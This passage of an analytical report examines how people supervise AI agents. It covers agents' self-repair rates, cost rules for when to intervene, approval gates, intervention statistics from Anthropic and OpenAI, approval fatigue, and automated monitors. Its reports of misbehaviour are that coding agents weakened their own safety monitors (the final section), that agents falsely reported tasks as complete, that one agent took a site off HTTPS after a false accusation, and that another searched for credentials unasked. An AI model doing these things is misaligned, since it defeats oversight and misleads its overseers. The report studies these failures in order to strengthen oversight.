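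Repairing only some of the errors in a run hardly helped. Agents completed 60.0% of the runs in which they repaired every error, 18.0% of those in which they repaired some and 20.6% of those in which they repaired none. One remaining error can block a task, but the gap may also arise because easier tasks make both repair and success more likely. Agents still failed 40% of the runs in which they repaired every recorded error, so a supervisor can't treat a log with no unrepaired errors as proof that the task succeeded.

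### A rule for a single error

Let s be the chance that the agent repairs an error by itself, U the cost of leaving the error unrepaired, and K the cost of interrupting. If the supervisor has to decide at once, and her help always works, she should step in when

(1 − s) × U > K

which is the same as U/K > 1/(1 − s). At the average desktop rate of s = 0.548, an unrepaired error must cost more than 2.2 times as much as an interruption. At Sonnet 4.5's rate of 0.659 it must cost about 2.9 times as much, and at the web rate of 0.328 only 1.5 times. If an interruption takes ten minutes, she should leave Sonnet 4.5 alone with any error that would cost less than 29 minutes.

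If waiting had no downside, as the rule assumes, she should never step in immediately. At least half of the repaired desktop errors, or about 27 of every 100 desktop errors overall, were gone within two steps. By waiting two steps, she would avoid those 27 interruptions and could still deal with the other 73 errors. The agent will repair at most 38% of those 73, so the cost ratio at which she should step in falls from 2.2 to 1.6.

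Stepping in immediately is justified only if the expected harm from delay outweighs the time saved by waiting. With ten-minute interruptions, waiting two steps saves 2.7 minutes on average. In the three-state model, an error has a 5% chance of becoming permanent at each step, or almost 10% over two steps. Waiting is then a mistake if permanent damage would be equivalent to losing more than about 28 minutes.

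But the danger usually lies in particular steps. In the migration, waiting is safe after the failed date import but not when the disk is full, because the next command may delete the only copy, which would make s zero.

### When help does harm

Help can also fail, or disrupt a run that was going well. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested interruptions triggered by a critic, a second model that predicts whether a run will fail. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to its text. As with Reitich's extra model call, the benefit depends on how much is going wrong to begin with. If interruptions rescue a share r of the runs that would otherwise fail and spoil a share d of the others, they improve success only when more than d/(r + d) of all runs would fail without them.

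In a pilot with Qwen-3-8B on the household tasks of ALFWorld, interrupting rescued 12% of runs that would have failed (r) and broke 56% of runs that would have succeeded (d). At those rates, interrupting would help only if more than 82% of runs were failing without it. About 89% were failing, and in the full test interrupting raised the success rate by up to 2.8 percentage points. On HotPotQA, a set of research questions, interrupting lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38%.

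The critic predicted failures well. Its AUROC, the chance that it rates a failing case as riskier than a successful one, was 0.94. But the agents reacted badly to its warnings. Even alarms raised only in runs that would otherwise fail would have added just four to eight points on HotPotQA. Nearly all the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent often already had the right answer and abandoned it. A person who knows what is wrong should rescue more runs than a generic warning does.

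The same two rates can go into the rule for a single error. If help fixes a lasting error with probability r and spoils a repair in progress with probability d, she should step in when

(1 − s) × r × U − s × d × U > K

At the average desktop rate, with r = 0.8 and d = 0.1, the cost ratio must exceed 3.3 instead of 2.2. With r = 0.5 and d = 0.3, it must exceed 16.

A supervisor may also see an error where there is none. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave agents verifiably correct work, then a message falsely blaming that work for a later problem. The agents could not access the facts that would have settled the matter. They damaged the correct work in 12.5% of runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 19.66% with Claude Opus 5 and 60.06% with MiniMax-M2.7. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol deleted a valid security certificate setting and took a website off HTTPS, although it had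 noted that no replacement existed.

A gate can hold back destructive commands until the agent cites checkable evidence or the user confirms a second time. In tests with two of the models, such a gate reduced the share of damaged runs from 41.9% to 11.9%. The gate may also delay justified corrections, but Mao and colleagues did not measure this because they tested only false accusations. A supervisor who suspects swapped addresses is probably safer asking the agent to compare a sample than telling it the addresses are wrong.

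### Predicting which errors will last

The rule would be more useful with a separate s for each error. *When to Intervene?* introduces ReCoF, which estimates s from the task and up to five recent steps, including screenshots. Small classifiers, trained on 559 past errors, detect patterns that came before an agent repaired an error or failed to. A language model separately predicts whether the agent will recover, and a formula weights the classifiers' scores differently depending on that prediction.

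ReCoF found 64% of the errors that Sonnet 4.5 did not repair, and 72% of its alarms were correct. The test had only about 63 errors for this model, of which 23 went unrepaired. A supervisor who followed the alarms would have stepped in about 20 times, 15 of them for unrepaired errors, and would have missed the other eight. Asking the language model alone would have found 13 of the 23.

When ReCoF flags an error, stepping in is worthwhile if leaving the error unrepaired would be more than 1.4 times as bad as an interruption. For errors it doesn't flag, the threshold is about 5 times, so the prediction affects the decision only between those two values. If an unrepaired error would be ten times as bad as an interruption, it is worth responding to every error, whatever ReCoF predicts.

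ReCoF also must be given the step that contains the error, so it doesn't help with latent errors. The study included no interventions, so it doesn't show whether help would have worked on the flagged errors.

In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an intervention that needs no person, called a refresh, in which the harness makes the agent look at its surroundings again. They ran Qwen3-14B on ALFWorld, sometimes showed it an outdated observation, and continued each run from the same point with and without a refresh. When the observation was two steps old, 17 of 106 runs succeeded only with an immediate refresh and 10 succeeded only without it. When the observation was correct, two runs succeeded only with the refresh and six only without it.

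Xiao and colleagues then trained a system to predict the chance of success with and without a refresh, and to refresh only when the expected gain justified the risk. It waited at least one step before intervening, and it intervened in 16.3% of new runs. Success rose from 70.33% to 73.33%, as the system rescued 11 runs and harmed two. It never disturbed a run with correct observations. They also tested a simpler system that reacted to signs of a faulty observation without predicting whether a refresh would help. It gained two points at a similar rate of intervention, too small a difference to rule out chance.

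### Choosing the moment in advance

All these methods start from a suspected error, but a supervisor can instead schedule checks in advance. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculate the schedule of checks that takes the least time. At each check, the user reviews the result so far. If it is wrong, she goes back through the steps to find and correct the first error, and the agent redoes everything from there. The calculation works backwards from the last step, choosing the best next check for every possible starting point.

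In a simulation with 48 people and tasks of eight to 16 steps, scheduled checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds compared with one check at the end. They saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Zhou and colleagues assume that after one wrong action everything stays wrong until the user intervenes. An agent that repairs many of its errors within a few steps would need fewer checks, because it would fix some errors before the next check. Their model accounts only for time, and they suggest adding mandatory checks before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is.

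**Asking when unsure.** This idea is most developed in robotics. In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), a robot calls a human supervisor when its situation is novel or risky. Novelty is measured by training several policies on different samples of the expert's data and seeing how much they disagree. Risk is the estimated chance that the robot will fail to reach its goal from its current state. The supervisor sets a budget, such as 1% of steps, and the system sets the novelty and risk thresholds so that about 1% of past situations exceed each one. The robot takes back control only when its actions agree with the supervisor's and the risk is well below the level that triggered the call, to avoid repeated handovers.

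The risk estimate already accounts for self-recovery because it is based on the robot's predicted success under its own policy. Situations the robot usually recovers from get low risk scores, so the robot calls for help less often as it learns to recover.

Ten people each supervised three simulated robots threading rings onto pegs, and played a card-matching game between calls for help. With ThriftyDAgger, which calls for help based on risk and novelty, they stepped in 7.9 times per session and the robots completed 9.2 tasks. When they had to watch the robots and decide for themselves when to step in, they did so 10.6 times, the robots completed 5.1 tasks, and they had no time for the game. In a separate test of a single robot with human help available, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts, compared with 12 when it called for help based only on risk and 18 when it did so based only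 on novelty.

*LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to computer-use agents, but the agent calls a stronger model instead of a person. The system compares the weak model's internal activity with recordings from its own past successes and failures. If the activity looks too much like a failure, either before the start or after any action, Claude Opus 5 takes over for the rest of the task. The weak model then observes, and every three steps it works out what it would do next. If its activity again resembles failure, Opus has to reconsider.

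With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the weak model, LEASH completed 73.7% of tasks and handed 64% of tasks to Opus. Handing over the same share at random gave 61.7%, and Opus alone completed 72.9% at a higher cost. Yet the signal during a run was weak, with an AUROC of about 0.6 on the two other models where it was measured (0.5 is chance). Much of the benefit came from having a strong model to call. If a person had to handle that 64% instead, the agent would save them little work.

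None of these signals measures how much damage an action could do. An agent can be confident and likely to finish its task even while it deletes the wrong database.

**Asking before risky actions** covers that case. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which rules block some actions, allow harmless ones and send the rest to a person, depending on whether the action can be undone and how much harm it could do. People who get too many prompts approve by reflex. The instructions in *SteerBench-Work* (2026), a test of models that decide when agents should ask, therefore call for asking only if an action both reaches a point of commitment and carries a real risk, for instance because it is destructive, costly or hard to reverse. *Guarded Commits* (2026) puts the approval inside the workflow, directly before the irreversible call, and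 records the evidence the reviewer saw.

How well review works depends heavily on what the reviewer sees. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject agents' requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Many of the harmful requests looked innocent without their history, such as a request to send an approved auditor a file that contained forbidden data.

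| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The further gain from stating the effect could be due to chance. Reviewers in a real company would see far fewer harmful requests and might be less alert.

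### Where the supervisor looks during the migration

In the migration, better repair moves the supervisor's attention from error messages to results and to the commands that commit the company to something.

| Moment | Agent that repairs nothing | Agent that repairs most visible errors |
|---|---|---|
| The date import fails (step 30) | She converts the dates | She waits, and steps in only if the import still fails after a few more steps |
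| A batch of records is finished (step 80) | Nobody checks the addresses | A script compares a sample, and the agent gets the first chance to fix a mismatch |
| The disk is full (step 150) | She makes room | The agent may clear temporary files, but needs her approval to delete a database |
| The website is about to switch over | The agent switches it | She reviews the comparison and approves the switch |

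Approving deletions would have been sensible with the old agent too, but that agent stopped at the full disk anyway.

Under the rule, this approval is worth requiring even when a bad deletion is very unlikely. Suppose that reviewing a deletion takes two minutes and that losing the records would set her back 200 hours. If she always spots a bad deletion, the review saves time on average whenever the chance of one is above one in 6,000. If she spots only 45% of them, as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did with a short description, the chance must be above one in 2,700. For the failed import, suppose that an interruption also takes two minutes, that the agent repairs nine such errors in ten and that an unrepaired one wastes ten minutes. Stepping in would then save one minute on average, which is less than the two minutes it takes.

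If the prompt only names the old database, she has little reason to refuse, since migrations normally end with deleting it. She needs to see that several tables exist nowhere else and that there is no backup. The prompt should also include the result of the address comparison.

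## How often people step in, and how well they watch

Robotics researchers count human interventions because each one takes a person's time and interrupts the robot's training. For coding agents, the main counts come from Anthropic and OpenAI and date from 2026. In both fields, people step in less as the machines improve. But most counts leave out the time people spend watching and reviewing, which is the other part of oversight load.

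### Robots in training

A robot that learns by trial and error needs somebody to put everything back after each attempt. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots to do this themselves. Each robot learns a forward policy, which attempts the task, and a reset policy, which returns the robot and its surroundings to the starting position.

Before the robot takes an action, the system also estimates how well the reset policy could restore the starting position afterwards. If the estimate is below a threshold, the robot skips the action and the reset policy takes over. A person performs a "hard reset" only when the reset policy has failed a set number of times.

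A simulated robot that pushes a puck, and can knock it out of reach, learned somewhat more slowly than with ordinary training but reached the same reward with half as many hard resets. A simulated cheetah that can run off a cliff needed about a tenth as many hard resets and ended with a higher reward, probably because it spent less time stuck below the cliff.

Part of this saving comes from replacing routine resets, since ordinary training uses a hard reset after every attempt. Changing the threshold isolates the gate's effect more cleanly. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% without adding steps. Lowering it led to more hard resets for both the puck-pusher and the cheetah.

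Here, learning to recover also reduces irreversible errors, because the robot learns which situations it can't get out of. It still makes some of those errors early in training, when it can't yet identify these situations well, but they are harmless in a simulator. A migration agent could similarly learn that it can't restore a deleted database, if it practises on disposable copies.

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced HIL-SERL, which trains real robots while a person stands by to take over the controls. The tasks include pushing a memory stick into its slot and fitting a timing belt. The intervention rate, which is the share of time steps under human control, fell during training. The robots reached a 100% success rate on nearly all the tasks within 1 to 2.5 hours of training. Robots trained with HG-DAgger, a version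 of DAgger in which the person decides when to take over, averaged 49.7%.

A person may still have to stay for the whole of training even if the intervention rate falls. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises HIL-SERL for needing human intervention throughout training, which takes a lot of labour. Suppose training takes two hours and the intervention rate falls steadily from 40% to zero. The person controls the robot for 24 minutes but has to be there for all 120. The paper's own method, AutoSERL, automates the interventions, for example when the robot gets stuck against an obstacle.

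What the person does during an intervention also affects how much the robot learns from it. *RaC* (2025) splits each intervention into a recovery part, in which the person moves the robot back to a position where the task was going well, and a correction part, in which they show it how to continue. This method had higher success rates than HG-DAgger-style corrections or complete demonstrations on three long tasks for two-armed robots: hanging a shirt, sealing an airtight lid and packing a takeaway box. It also improved more with additional data. This fits the theory of imitation learning, in which a policy handles problems better if its training examples include them.

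The newest methods are designed to learn more from each intervention or to remove the need for a person to intervene. *ReF-HIL* (2026) also learns from up to ten of the robot's own actions just before a person took over, which may have caused the problem. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a second agent to decide when to intervene and when to hand back control, though a person can still override both this agent and the robot's policy.

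Both papers measure human effort as the share of steps under human control, which leaves out time spent watching without intervening. They also measure this share while a robot learns a particular task in a laboratory, so it is only indirect evidence of how much supervision the robot would need in actual use.

### Coding agents at Anthropic

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that between August and December 2025, Anthropic staff using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, went from 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3. The agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period.

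It is unclear how much of this 39% fall came from better recovery. The models and the software around them changed, and the staff gained experience and may have chosen different tasks. Sessions also have no fixed length, so people who split their work into shorter sessions would intervene less per session even with the same agent.

The two results may not describe the same work, either. Claude sorted the sessions into four levels of complexity and judged whether each task succeeded. The success rate covers only the hardest level, but Anthropic mentions no such restriction for the number of interventions. A company could better isolate the effect of recovery by randomly assigning staff an older or newer agent for similar tasks and recording what prompted each intervention.

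Anthropic examined why people interrupt the agent and why the agent stops by itself, using 500,000 cases of each from its wider user base. Claude sorted the reasons, and the table lists only the common ones.

| Why people interrupt the agent | Share | Why the agent stops | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
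| The agent is slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They have enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They want to take the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

Better recovery could reduce mainly the interruptions in the first two rows, which make up 49% of the total. It would remove only some of those, because an agent can't work out a fact that only the user knows. At least 19% of interruptions have nothing to do with errors.

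The agent stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Each question takes some of the user's time, but a request for a missing credential takes only a minute or so to answer. The PocketOS agent went looking for a credential by itself instead of asking.

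**Experienced users** supervise differently. Claude Code asks for permission before each action unless the user turns on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 do so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupt more. They do so in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work between the moment the agent starts and the moment it stops.)

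Anthropic's explanation is that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. And they may have been different from the start. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so someone had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 by the time the study came out in February.

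The study also covers other companies' agents through a sample of almost a million tool calls to Anthropic's models. People were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Approving each action becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so the longest tasks tend to get the least supervision per step.

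Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. But if these calls were spread randomly, a 200-step run would average 1.6 of them, and 80% of such runs would contain at least one. They are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, so many runs would have none and others would have several.

A supervisor who approved only the irreversible actions would read one or two requests per run instead of 200. But software would have to recognise those actions in advance, which is difficult from a single call because, for example, the command that deletes a database looks the same whether or not a backup exists.

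### Whole tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI tracks how many of its researchers' tasks agents finish and how many of those needed human help, grouping tasks by how long they would take a person. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that agents became more successful between January and July, but that people had intervened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A high success rate can therefore include many tasks that needed human help.

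OpenAI published a follow-up in November that counts only tasks completed without human help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the results for March and October.

| Time a person would need | Completed without help, March | Completed without help, October | Failed or needed help, March | Failed or needed help, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 77% | 54% |
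| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 87% | 65% |

The success rates at least doubled, but the share of tasks that failed or needed help fell by only 30% in the shorter group and 25% in the longer. A researcher who delegates one and a half times as many two-to-four-hour tasks as in March would therefore have slightly more tasks that need her attention.

These figures don't isolate recovery either. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents. That could shift the overall success rate considerably, because agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models. At these rates, an agent given equal numbers of both would succeed at 52%, and the same agent given four monitoring tasks for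 every coding task would succeed at 68%.

### More agents per person

People have also started to run more agents. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. By October, according to The Rundown AI, the average was 5.7 per researcher, and more than two thirds of researchers had, on average, at least four agents running at once at their daily peak.

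If the two figures are comparable, agent time per person rose by 84% in about two months. To keep each researcher's number of interventions constant, interventions per hour of agent time would have had to fall by 46%. Interventions at Anthropic fell by 39% over four months, but that figure is per session, so it is only a rough guide. However, not every agent needs its own supervisor. OpenAI's counts of simultaneous agents include those started by other agents, and a researcher may deal only with the lead agent.

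Oversight load can therefore fall per step while rising per task and per person. In the invented example below, a supervisor first oversees one agent doing one-hour tasks, and later six agents doing eight-hour tasks. Each agent takes 100 steps an hour, and she works eight hours a day.

| | One agent, one-hour tasks | Six agents, eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per day | 800 | 4,800 |
| Tasks per day | 8 | 6 |
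| Interventions per task | 2 | 2 |
| Interventions per 100 steps | 2 | 0.25 |
| Interventions per hour of her day | 2 | 1.5 |
| Time per intervention | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Review of each finished task | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Load per 100 steps | 15 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Load per task | 15 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Load per person per day | 2 hours | 7 hours |

She intervenes less often, both per step and per hour, and the agents do six times as much work. But her work rises from two hours a day to seven, because she has more agents and each intervention and review takes longer. Neither change alone would produce this increase. With six agents and five minutes for each intervention and review, she would spend 90 minutes a day. With one agent and the longer times, she would spend 70 minutes.

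Better recovery lengthens the mean time to failure, which lowers the number of interventions per step. The company decides how long the tasks are and how many agents each person supervises, and it may use all the time saved to get more done. That can be worthwhile, since the load per 100 steps has fallen by 42%. But a supervisor who is busy for seven hours out of eight has little spare time, so when two agents need her at once, one has to wait. If it keeps working in the meantime, its error may spread.

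Some of the time saved is that of people other than the researchers using the agents. OpenAI mentions several teams that used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. A count of how often researchers step in would not include the time these teams saved.

The published figures also don't show how much of a person's day goes into supervision. A later Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, but that time includes giving instructions and doing their own work as well as checking the agent's.

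### Rare alarms and lost skill

The example assumes that an intervention takes longer when tasks are long and trouble is rare. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gives good reason to expect this. It applies an idea that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine can do, the less its operators practise the work and follow what is going on, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. The paper summarises the effect as "oversight degrades the overseer".

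Supervision is difficult partly because there is so much to read. To understand a run, a supervisor may need to read the agent's reasoning, the tools it chose, the values it passed to them and its changes of plan. A supervisor who approved every step would already have seen much of this, but one the agent calls at step 150 has to reconstruct it.

Developers cope by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. In the migration, a developer using either shortcut would have missed the swapped addresses, because the plan was to copy the addresses into the right columns and the row counts matched.

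Over a longer period, supervisors may also lose the skill they need to spot mistakes. An engineer who has not moved a database by hand for two years may need longer to see why an address column looks wrong, and a new employee who has only ever supervised agents may not see it at all. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of lost skill and weaker critical thinking among people who rely on automation, but the evidence about people who supervise agents is more limited. Some of it is developers' own accounts, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity looked at people writing essays with a language model. None of this evidence measures how many of an agent's mistakes a supervisor catches.

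Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, often in the middle of a plan. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to get used to them. This is a plausible argument rather than a measurement.

It is harder to stay alert when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a supervisor gets 20 requests for approval a day. If one in ten is harmful, she sees two a day and has good reason to read carefully. If one in 1,000 is harmful, she sees one every 50 working days, and she would be right 99.9% of the time if she approved everything without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues call it approval fatigue when people stop paying close attention to the requests they approve.

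The number of harmful requests that get through is

n × h × (1 − c)

where n is the number of requests, h the share that are harmful and c the share of harmful requests that she catches. Take 1,000 requests. If 1% are harmful and she catches 80% of those, two get through. If the agent improves until only 0.5% are harmful, but her attention slips and she catches only half of them, 2.5 get through. A catch rate below 60% would cancel the whole benefit of an agent that makes half as many harmful requests. These numbers are invented, and Mitchell and colleagues give no catch rates from which to estimate real ones.

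Anthropic found that experienced users interrupt more often. This is some evidence against the most pessimistic version of this argument, since people who had stopped watching probably wouldn't interrupt more. But the number of interruptions doesn't measure what share of the errors they caught. A drop in interruptions would also be ambiguous. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking how often reviewers disagree with the agent, and treat a decline as a sign that reviewers are deferring to the agent. But reviewers would also disagree less if the agent had improved.

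The company can tell these explanations apart by planting known errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, in the agent's output and recording how many the supervisor notices. If she catches 18 out of 20, her true catch rate is probably between 68% and 99%. Collecting 20 real cases would take nearly four years at one harmful request every ten weeks. Canaries also give her something to find, which may help her stay alert.

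Mitchell and colleagues point out that testing people in this way is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge employees. Staff might also become good at spotting planted errors without getting better at spotting real ones. The company must also make sure that a planted error never reaches its live systems.

Their other remedies include breaks, moving people between tasks and having them regularly do the work without an agent. All of these use up some of the time the agent saved. For example, half a day of manual work a week takes 10% of a 40-hour week.

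Tired reviewers could also affect training. If developers use people's approvals as a reward, and reviewers approve anything that reads smoothly, reinforcement learning could make agents better at producing confident summaries that are easy to approve. That would weaken oversight further. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk and have not observed it in a deployed agent.

### Automated monitors and better summaries

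Software can take over part of the watching. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree that this is mainly a problem of tools. They recommend automatic checks for anything that needs no judgement, and suggest that agents group related changes so that a person can review them together.

OpenAI's results for monitoring training runs are encouraging, because people tend to lose concentration when they watch a long process for occasional trouble. But the 79% success rate is far from complete coverage. It also applies to model training, and finding a mistaken belief in another agent's work may be much harder. In earlier tests by Rahman and colleagues, the best language models found the first mistake in less than a third of failed runs.

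An imperfect monitor can still help a supervisor. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 actions are harmful and that a supervisor who reads all 1,000 catches five. A monitor flags eight of the harmful actions and 2% of the harmless ones, so she now reads only 28. More than a quarter of those are harmful, which gives her reason to pay attention. If she catches 80% of the harmful actions she sees, she stops six or seven instead of five.

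The arrangement fails if the monitor misses too many harmful actions. With the same 80%, it has to flag more than about six of the ten to beat her unaided reading, because she never sees the ones it misses. A monitor built on a similar model may also share the agent's blind spots.

Summaries can save a supervisor from reading the whole log. They work best when the agent has already diagnosed the problem and leaves the supervisor a clear decision. The Rundown AI describes a case from Anthropic in which Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer made one decision instead of tracing the fault.

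But an agent's summary can't report errors the agent didn't detect. In Li's tests, agents usually reported the task as completed even when they had duplicated an action. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that explanations can be wrong and can settle a reader's opinion before she looks at the evidence. They recommend comparing the agent's summary with the raw record of its actions, which software can partly do.

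An agent with enough access may also interfere with its monitor. EconoTimes reports that, according to an OpenAI incident report from October, two of the company's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. If an agent can edit its monitor, the monitor can stop working without anyone noticing, and a supervisor who relies on it would take the lack of alerts to mean that nothing is wrong. The company should keep the monitor's code and settings where the agent can't change them, and plant canaries to test the monitor as well as the people.
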